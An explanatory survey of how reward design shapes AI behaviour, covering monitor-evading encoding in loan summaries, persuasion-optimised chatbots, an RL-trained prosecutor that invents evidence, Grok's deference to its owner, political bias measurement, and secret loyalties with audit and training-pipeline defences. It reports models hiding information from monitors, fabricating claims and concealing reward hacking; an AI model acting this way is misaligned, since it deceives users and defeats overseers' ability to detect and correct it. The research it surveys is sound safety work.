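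In a second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an otherwise identical English one, then used the tone to decide. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

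The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The trained model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, this time to signal it to the frozen copy.

This conflicts with the advice to ask for feedback after the outcome is known, which worked well for Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots. Farquhar and colleagues note that Liang's team was addressing sycophancy, which needs only a single step. They argue that rewarding outcomes encourages a capable system to arrange them over several steps in ways nobody understands. For future systems that surpass people, they think it would be safer to give approval in advance and tackle sycophancy by other means, such as helping overseers tell good answers from bad ones. Until then, a developer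 might still use feedback given in hindsight for a chatbot that recommends televisions, and approval in advance for a system that acts on its own for hours.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not address answers that mislead the overseer in a single step, and that a system trained with it still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They recommend making each step the largest the overseer can evaluate accurately.

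MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. In Go this loss would be pointless, since the rules define winning exactly. Accepting it makes more sense where the reward might be wrong and a baffling strategy could be either a discovery or a trick. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the loss was not yet justified and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They also warned that a capable system trained against a monitor may learn to evade it, as theirs did with the loans.

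## Designers who reward persuasion, engagement or a political line

In the experiments with raters and AI judges, the developers wanted correct answers, but the reward measured correctness badly. A reward can also measure exactly what the designer wants, such as a sale, a vote or another hour of someone's attention. The system then needs no loophole to raise its reward, because it can do so by influencing people in the way the designer hoped.

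Steering by designers is hard to object to in general, because every reward steers a model toward some behavior. A reward for politeness makes a chatbot polite even to people who would prefer bluntness, and a reward for safety makes it discourage things that some users want to do. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, argues that every major AI system reflects its creator's worldview, citing Microsoft Copilot's corporate caution and Claude's emphasis on safety as examples. If so, an objection to steering needs a test that separates legitimate design from manipulation.

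### Disclosure, interests and the chance to refuse

Disclosure is one possible safeguard. Snoswell thinks the important difference between companies is how open they are about the values they build in. Elliot (2026) similarly argues in *AI has an opinion and it usually leans left* that users have a right to know a chatbot's agenda.

Influence can be manipulative even when it is disclosed, as in Klenk's example of a subscription that is tiring to cancel. Disclosure is also often partial. xAI publishes the system prompts for its chatbot Grok, but its instructions to raters became public only because journalists obtained internal documents.

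A second test is whether the influence serves the user's interests. Somebody has to decide what those interests are, and Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives they compared for doing so were flawed. The test is also too permissive, since it would allow a case Noggle describes, in which a friend manipulates a woman into staying away from an abusive partner.

The third test is whether people can refuse the influence or contest it. A voter can close the door on a canvasser, and a rival party can answer a television advertisement. Private conversations with a chatbot are harder to contest because rival parties never hear them. People cannot refuse influence they have not noticed, so this test depends partly on disclosure.

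No single test seems sufficient, so a designer who wants to avoid manipulation should probably meet all three. This matters most when the reward has little to do with what the user came for. Someone who asks a general assistant to explain a tax proposal doesn't expect advocacy, as they would if they asked a campaign's chatbot why they should vote for its candidate.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

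In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a designer can gain by optimising for persuasion. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a 100-point scale, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

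The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move the listener's opinion, instead of whether a rater would prefer it. It worked as follows:

1. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 56,283 earlier conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with the resulting change in opinion.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation so far.
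3. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method selects among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot, so it is not reinforcement learning, but it applies similar pressure. Suppose one reply in ten contains an impressive but doubtful statistic, and the reward model always scores such replies highest. With 12 candidates per turn, the chance that at least one contains such a statistic is 1 − 0.9¹², so the participant sees one in 72% of turns instead of 10%. With 20 candidates, the figure is 88%.

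The study compared this with other ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial chatbots | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

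Post-training, the training that follows text prediction, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Instructions raised it by as much as 27%, from 8.34 points with a basic instruction to be persuasive to 10.60 with an instruction to use facts. The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build a strong persuader without a large developer's permission.

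The reward model increased the persuasiveness of commercial chatbots much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is because these chatbots write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose between. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o must have come from something OpenAI changed, but outsiders cannot tell what that was or whether the company was trying to increase persuasiveness.

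Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The models that made the most checkable claims were the most persuasive, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

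The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Pushing a model to make more claims seems to make it run out of true ones. A designer who wants an honest advocate might be able to remove the falsehoods without losing much persuasiveness, but a reward for changed opinions creates no incentive to do so.

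About 40% of the persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes debating policy with a machine. Using facts may not always make models more persuasive, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall benefit from instructing them to use information. In that study, Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

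American campaigns have begun to try such systems on real voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's voice, exchange personalised texts with thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns use AI texting mainly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative says that AI agents will eventually phone voters to win them over. None of these reports shows that a campaign has trained a model on how voters' opinions changed, but a campaign that stores its conversations and polls the same voters afterwards would have the data to do so.

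### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further and used reinforcement learning to change the persuader itself. Their training environment was a courtroom game built from 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays a juror. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three turns in which to argue for conviction. After each turn, the juror states a probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward is

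(juror's final belief − juror's initial belief) + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encourages properly laid-out answers. Because the evidence is a closed list, an auditor can check whether the prosecutor has made any up. Wei and colleagues used a language model to do this and to look for 11 *misaligned* strategies in all, such as misrepresenting evidence, impersonating an authority and pressing the juror to change its belief.

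A stubborn juror starts with a 0.1 belief in guilt, so the largest possible shift is 0.9. The smaller prosecutor, with four billion parameters, achieved a shift of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps, which left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In an 1804 case about a killing during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, one invented claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

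The reward did not require the prosecutor to invent claims. Misrepresentation, pressure and false evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift, but so was plain logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these strategies, so training strengthened whichever ones the prosecutor happened to find. An eight-billion-parameter version also more than doubled its invented claims in two games it had never trained on, one about selling houses and the other about nutrition.

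To find out whether the prosecutor was lying or confused, the researchers showed it claims it had invented and asked whether each was true of the case. It got worse at recognizing that the claims were false as training went on, and did worse still when asked in the middle of its argument in court. Some of the inventions therefore seem more like errors that training had stopped it from noticing than lies.

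Telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden helped at first. Examples of honest argument helped more, but prosecutors trained only on belief change soon returned to forbidden strategies. Sometimes the model's written reasoning listed a strategy as prohibited just before the model used it. Training the model to recognise what it had made up raised its accuracy at that task to almost 100% but barely changed its behaviour in court.

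Wei and colleagues got better results with a penalty that subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy the prosecutor used. Such a strategy increased the total reward only if it moved the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. They got the best results by combining the penalty with written guidance and with examples of honest argument from GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model.

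| Training | Change in misaligned strategies per game | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for belief change only | Up by more than 25% | +76% (smaller model), +132% (larger) |
| With guidance and penalty | −57%, −55% | +27%, +26% |
| With guidance, penalty and honest examples | −72%, −61% | +31%, +49% |

The combined method brought both small models to about the same balance of persuasiveness and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. But it gave up more than half of the possible gain in persuasion, which a company paid by results might not accept.

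Another weakness is that the penalty counts each kind of strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. This may partly explain why distortion fell less than pressure did. The same language model also played the juror, imposed the penalty and audited the results, so a prosecutor that had learned to hide its tricks from that model would appear to have stopped using them. No human jurors took part who might have noticed the tricks.

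### Time, sales and advertising

Commercial designers rarely reward a change of belief directly. They are more likely to reward something that makes money, such as time spent, subscriptions or purchases. When Meta rewarded its chatbot for getting heart reactions, the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. A reward for longer conversations would discourage goodbyes.

Consider a companion app, whose product is a simulated friend, and a user who says good night. The numbers here are invented. A simple farewell scores 0.9 for helpfulness and has a 10% chance of getting another message. A reply that hints at a secret the companion has been waiting to share scores 0.6 and has a 50% chance. If the designer gives weight w to further messages and 1 − w to helpfulness, the two replies earn

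farewell: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1w

hint: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.5w

The hint earns more reward once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Training can produce the hint without anyone writing it or wanting it, and the designer may see only that conversations have become longer. Under Klenk's indifference criterion this is manipulation, because training selected the hint for its effect, not for giving the user a good reason to stay. It also fails the third test especially directly, because the system is rewarded for weakening the user's attempt to leave.

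A separate system might place a labelled advertisement beside a chatbot's answer without giving the chatbot any information about it. If the chatbot's reward doesn't depend on advertising, the chatbot has no incentive to steer users towards the product. But if the designer adds revenue to the reward, the chatbot could get more reward by recommending whichever products bring in the most money. A label on the advertisement would not warn users about that, because the influence would be in the answer.

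Even the first arrangement can fail if a company trains several versions of its chatbot and keeps the one that brings in the most advertising revenue. As with population-based training, that choice favours any version that happens to steer conversations towards shopping. A promise that advertisements do not affect answers therefore needs to cover the choice between versions as well as the reward. An outsider who saw only the labels and the finished answers could not check whether the company had kept that promise.

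Models may bargain unfairly even when pursuing an ordinary commercial goal. Wei and colleagues cite a business simulation by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies on suppliers to get a better price. The suppliers were simulated, but a designer who rewards a sales chatbot only for its margins should expect similar behavior toward customers.

### How a political line gets into a model

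Designers can bias a chatbot politically at several stages. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) lists changing the training data, rewarding the desired answers in post-training, and *distillation*, in which a new model learns from an existing one. Snoswell also lists system prompts and filters. Changing the data is expensive, while editing a system prompt takes minutes.

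The ratings used in post-training are less visible than a system prompt and can have a large effect. xAI employs people it calls AI tutors to write and judge answers. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes internal documents in which the company told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Snoswell notes that, in the same documents, xAI also told tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion to confirm or deny a user's bias. Every developer that uses raters needs to give them instructions, so the concern is how much a small slant in those instructions can affect the model's answers.

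Suppose a starting model is equally likely to write either of two replies to a political question, and the instructions lead raters to prefer one of them 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With the penalty β set to 1, the trained policy writes the favoured reply 60% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.2, that rises to 88%. A designer could truthfully say that the raters were nearly balanced and still release a model that strongly favoured one side.

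### Grok and the opinions of its owner

Grok is the best-documented case of a political dispute over a chatbot's design, partly because its prompts are easy to obtain and partly because its owner, Elon Musk, comments publicly on its politics. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025 a user found instructions telling Grok 3 to ignore any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who led xAI's engineering, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had joined the company. When Fortune (2025) asked Grok about Musk and misinformation, it answered that he did amplify disinformation.

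In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's prompt to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that users saw a new tilt to the right, including an answer that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Within days Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Nazis, and xAI apologised. Snoswell thinks the line about the media, and another encouraging well-supported but politically incorrect claims, probably contributed.

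The behaviour that attracted the most attention that month did not match any instruction. The programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes how the model's visible reasoning included a search of X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel". Other users saw the same kind of search, though in one reported case Grok looked for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

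Willison read the system prompt, which Grok would repeat on request, and found nothing in it about Musk. His best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's view when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. A small test supported this. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and compared both sides at length. He thought there was a good chance that xAI had not intended this behavior.

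xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but then searched for what Musk or the company had said in order to align itself with the company. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said that this was not its desired policy and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

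The explanation is plausible and fits what Willison saw. It does not establish why the model had learned to align itself with its owner, because the habit could have come from sources other than the prompt, including training, which nobody outside xAI could examine. The Grok 3 instruction shows that somebody at xAI meant to protect Musk and Trump from criticism. The Grok 4 searches show that the model deferred to Musk, but not that anyone planned it. Users had good reason to dislike that deference either way.

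### Forced choices in the 2026 midterms

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the US midterm elections. It told them to give one name and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

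OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested an interface for developers with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell people how to vote. The researchers confirmed that both companies' consumer apps refused, although Parikh later got similar recommendations from them with simple tricks. OpenAI's objection is fair about ChatGPT's default behaviour, but it is a weaker defence of the model, because other companies build products on the developer interface and those products may lack ChatGPT's safeguards.

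A forced choice also exaggerates a model's preference. A model that favours one party only slightly, by 55 to 45, will choose that party every time if it always names the candidate it favours. The 97% figure shows that GPT's preference nearly always points the same way under this prompt, but it is weak evidence of how strong that preference is or how much it affects ordinary answers. Parikh expects the preference to show up in less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, but the study did not test that. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of Americans said they use chatbots for election information.

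TechCrunch asked Parikh to repeat 30 of the races with web search turned off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. Parikh concluded that GPT's lean came from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and that Grok's came from what it searched for and which sites it read. With search on, Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, and on the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, which all have content deals with OpenAI.

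Thirty races are a small sample, and three choices cannot establish what Grok prefers without a search engine. Every request to Grok also included about 1,240 *tokens*, or word fragments, of extra input that the researchers had not written and could not read. Parikh called them potentially "hidden instructions". In Sizov's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, he adds that Grok's reasoning reads as if it had been told that certain positions were desirable. The extra text might contain a political instruction or only directions for using the search tool.

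### Why a lean does not prove intent

A model can acquire a political lean that its designer never wanted. The social network Gab advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, yet in a Washington Post test reported by The Decoder, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. A likely cause is that chatbots learn from much the same text, and some learn from other models' outputs. According to GenAI Works, Musk testified in court in 2026 that xAI had used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok. Grok could therefore have inherited some of OpenAI's choices.

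People other than a model's designers can also influence its answers. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) describes adversaries who plant material on the open web for chatbots to find and repeat, and reports that a sanctioned Russian operation received favourable treatment in five leading models. Less sinister efforts also work, as NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports. Chatbots kept returning to Georgia senator Jon Ossoff's web pages because they were detailed and clearly labelled, which gave him an advantage over his opponent.

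The size and even the direction of a model's political lean depend on how someone measures it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans mostly saw nearly all the models as leaning left. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans judged Grok to be the most left-wing model of all in 2025. A year later, a newer Grok chose Republicans 92% of the time when forced to vote after a web search. These results don't contradict each other, since the first concerns how people perceive written answers and the second concerns forced votes. But someone who inferred the owner's intentions from only the first result would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who used only the second.

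Every measure of political bias also needs a definition of neutral. If people rate an accurate answer about a disputed fact as left-wing or right-wing, a truthful model will appear to lean that way. Vetto avoids part of this problem by checking whether a chatbot describes two Brazilian presidential candidates' economic positions in comparable depth, which does not require deciding who is right. A model could pass that check and still favour one candidate in its choice of words.

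A neutral score therefore does not rule out manipulation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes *covert political bias*, in which a model adds caveats to one side's arguments or examines one side's claims more severely. Each answer can be defended on its own, so researchers can see the pattern only by comparing many answers to matched questions about the left and the right. The paper proposes training models to treat such pairs consistently. This should work against uneven treatment whatever its cause, which is useful when nobody can establish intent. It cannot help where real differences between the two cases justify different answers.

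To show that a designer caused a lean, investigators would need to compare the released model with one trained the same way but without the disputed reward, data or instruction. They would also need records of why someone made that choice to show that the designer intended the lean. Rater guidelines and prompt histories are better evidence of intent than any survey of the model's answers, and such surveys might not reveal a loyalty that an insider has concealed. Intent matters less once a developer has good evidence that its model favours one party, because if it then does nothing, the lean is partly its own decision.

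### Governments that want a say in the answers

Governments can influence a chatbot's politics by pressuring its designer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the system.

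The second principle depends on intent and disclosure, so it resembles the first of the three tests. A developer can comply by publishing its system prompt, specification or evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request basic documents and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about post-training, filters, tests on paired political questions, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The list omits raters' instructions and the reward, although its item on actions that affect factual accuracy might cover them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, points out that the guidance does not bar agencies from buying any particular model.

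As a disclosure rule this is fairly mild, and it requires information that users of any political persuasion might want. But the order also singles out an ideology, treating diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a dogma. Its definition includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. A Brookings commentary raises the question of what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. A developer that wanted to keep its government contracts might decide it was safest to train its model to avoid topics the government disliked. If it sold the same model to the public, everyone else would get those answers too, even though no agency had asked for that.

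The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that reaches further. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report the agency's view that companies may break the law if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives", which could include companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups. Elliot supports treating undisclosed bias as deception. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) objects that the agency is claiming the power to judge political answers and calling it consumer protection.

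Elliot is right that a company deceives its customers if it advertises neutrality and secretly rewards a political line. But to enforce a rule against that, somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, and a government has its own interest in the decision. A rule that banned only false statements about how a company trained its model would avoid most of this problem, because an investigator could check those statements against the company's records without deciding which answers are neutral.

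Governments may influence a model even without contacting its developer. A study described in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) found that major models were likely to refuse to criticise leaders who restrict speech. Some developers censor deliberately, and Snoswell gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek, which blocks discussion of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Other models could refuse without their developers intending to censor, because the models are cautious about living politicians in general or were trained on text from countries where criticism is already scarce. In the second case, a government that had silenced its critics at home would also have influenced chatbots abroad.

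## Hidden loyalties put into a model by insiders

A user found the instruction protecting Elon Musk and Donald Trump in Grok 3's system prompt, and a survey can detect a political lean that appears in most of a model's answers. An insider who wanted to steer a model without leaving either kind of evidence could try to train a *secret loyalty* into it, an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests. Researchers call that actor the *principal*, which might be a government, a company, or a person such as the head of an AI developer.

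### How a secret loyalty differs from bias and accident

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, classify these loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do for the principal. These invented examples concern a loyalty to a mining company:

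| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | Recommends the company when asked about one particular contract | Gives whatever advice about that contract would help the company most |
| Broad activation | Repeats the same favourable claim whenever mining comes up | Looks for ways to help the company in any task, from drafting laws to writing software |

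A narrow, fixed loyalty is close to an ordinary backdoor. Kwon's *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* (2026) explains that whoever plants a backdoor chooses both the cue and the response in advance. With a broad loyalty, they supply only an aim, and the model works out when and how to serve it, so there may be no cue for an auditor to find.

A model needs more ability to serve an aim flexibly than to respond to a cue. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, but might soon have them. The loyal models that researchers have built for study are mostly narrow, so the evidence is weakest for flexible loyalty, which is the most worrying kind.

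If a developer's model specification said that its assistant would favour the developer's own products, customers could object or leave. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal with open loyalties like this, but that concealed ones need technical defences.

Political bias often falls between the two. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic bias the easiest kind of tampering to detect, because it shows up whenever someone asks enough questions about sensitive subjects. That may be a little optimistic, since different measures of a model's political lean can disagree, but the evidence is at least present in the model's ordinary answers.

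Training can also accidentally produce something like a loyalty. Grok 4 looked up Musk's views before answering some political questions, though nobody has shown that xAI intended this. Forethought's definition covers only loyalties that someone caused on purpose. The distinction matters to investigators because whoever created a deliberate loyalty may have left traces in the developer's records. It matters less to users, who could get the same slanted advice either way.

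### Who might want one

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (*AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025) think the most likely principal is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. Banerjee and Aarne rank foreign states first because they have large budgets and a record of sabotaging important technology. They rate insiders as moderately likely, since the threat of prison deters some of them. The categories overlap because a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee.

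This disagreement makes only a limited difference to the defences, since both kinds of attacker would benefit from the same access. Junior engineers often work directly with the training data, code and model weights without attracting much attention. Executives may be less involved in this work, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that they can often override security controls, present an unusual request as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. Outsiders have less access, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user could make a model trained on user feedback produce false claims and insecure code.

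Davidson and colleagues connect secret loyalties to seizures of power. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed the cooperation of other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can resign and employees can talk to the press. AI systems that replaced those people could remove this check. If a government openly commissioned military robots that obeyed only its leader, the public might stop it. Robots with a secret loyalty could appear law-abiding in security tests and later support whoever they were secretly loyal to.

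A military AI system could inherit its loyalty from an earlier system at the company that developed it. In the scenario that most concerns Davidson and colleagues, a company's own AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors. A loyal system could then make the next generation loyal too, and so on until a government bought one of its descendants for military use. Few people would be in a position to notice, because few would be involved in the development.

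This argument depends on several things that have not happened. AI systems would have to surpass leading experts in areas such as strategy and cyberattack, governments would have to rely on them to use force, and auditors would have to miss the loyalty repeatedly. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a flexible loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because it would take so much technical work. They expected it to become much easier as AI research was automated. AI systems now do a growing share of that research, so this obstacle has probably shrunk.

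A secret loyalty could do serious damage without a coup. Banerjee and Aarne give as examples intelligence software that consistently underestimates an adversary, policy briefings that favour a foreign government, and a coding assistant that leaves weaknesses in important systems. These require much less of the model than seizing power does.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal that it was doing so, then tested whether four teams who did not know the model's objective could discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

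According to Davidson and colleagues, the team that failed had only *black-box access*, meaning it could give the model inputs and read the outputs but could not examine the model itself. Every team with access to the training data found the objective.

Useful methods included searching that data and examining the model's internal activity with *sparse autoencoders*, which break this activity down into features that people can try to interpret. The investigators also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, which can bring out information that it withholds in its usual role. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

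One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference. If one of the four had been certain to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. But later work also suggests that access matters. When AI agents replayed the game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the most useful tools were those for interpreting the model's internals and searching its training data. In another game, which Sheshadri and colleagues also mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

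Since the original game, whose hidden objective was not a loyalty to anyone, researchers have planted loyalties in test models. Auditors without access to the models' internals or training data have missed them.

AuditBench is a broader test whose results seem at first to contradict those of the game. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one additional tool at a time. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

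| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, with a second AI writing varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, with changes to the model's internals meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Tools that used the models' internals helped with some models and hurt with others. The honesty adjustment did particularly badly because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

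These results reflect the investigator's limits more than the value of access. None of its tools let it search the training data, which had been very useful in the game. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that it often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable AI or a human expert might have done better.

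In other respects the benchmark was easier than a real audit. The investigator was told to look for a planted behaviour, and every model had one. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and must avoid accusing a company whose model is sound. The average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the models, so auditors who see a method work well on one group of models may trust it too much on another.

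### Protecting the training process

An auditor who can see how a developer made a model has more evidence than one who sees only the finished model. Several defences therefore protect the *training pipeline* (the data, code and computers that produce the model).

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records that nobody can alter undetected, showing who changed the training data, how they processed it and who approved each release. Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the history of changes to the code and logs from any AI systems that helped write it. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the records should also cover the reward, including the instructions to raters and the weight on each signal, because a small change to either can have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

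Records can show that an employee changed a dataset but may not show why, and a harmful change could look like routine maintenance. The records help only if somebody reads them. Complete records are hard to keep because saving the full state of a large model at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. An auditor also cannot simply repeat the training and check for the same result, because training usually involves some randomness.

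Once training has finished, the developer can take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping copies of the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly checking the model against them. This should reveal whether someone has tampered with the model or replaced it, but not whether it already had a hidden loyalty when the developer took the fingerprint. The check is also little help during training, when the weights are supposed to change.

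Requiring several people to approve a change makes it harder for one insider to act alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend that more than one person review all the code used in development, and that separate human teams control different stages even after AI can do the work. The rule has to apply to executives as well, or the people with the most power could exempt themselves.

The number of reviewers matters less than their independence. If three people check a suspicious change separately, and each has a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them miss it is 12.5%. If all three rely on the same AI-written summary and it leaves out the problem, they will probably all miss it. Reviewers can also collude or defer to a senior colleague. Banerjee and Aarne add that keeping teams apart slows their work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole process.

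Davidson and colleagues think these rules would help even though a determined chief executive might abolish them, because many people who would seize power if it were easy would not plan to do so from the start. Removing a safeguard that others at the company already accept would also attract attention.

Screening the training data is another defence. Lamerton and Roger found that an AI monitor could identify planted examples, but that a smaller share of its warnings were correct when those examples were rarer. For example, suppose a filter catches 99% of planted examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a million examples that include 1,000 planted ones, it flags 990 planted and 999 ordinary examples, so about half of its warnings are correct. If only ten are planted, it still flags about 1,000 ordinary examples, and only about 1% of its warnings are correct. Discarding all the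 flagged examples may remove useful data, while checking them by hand takes time.

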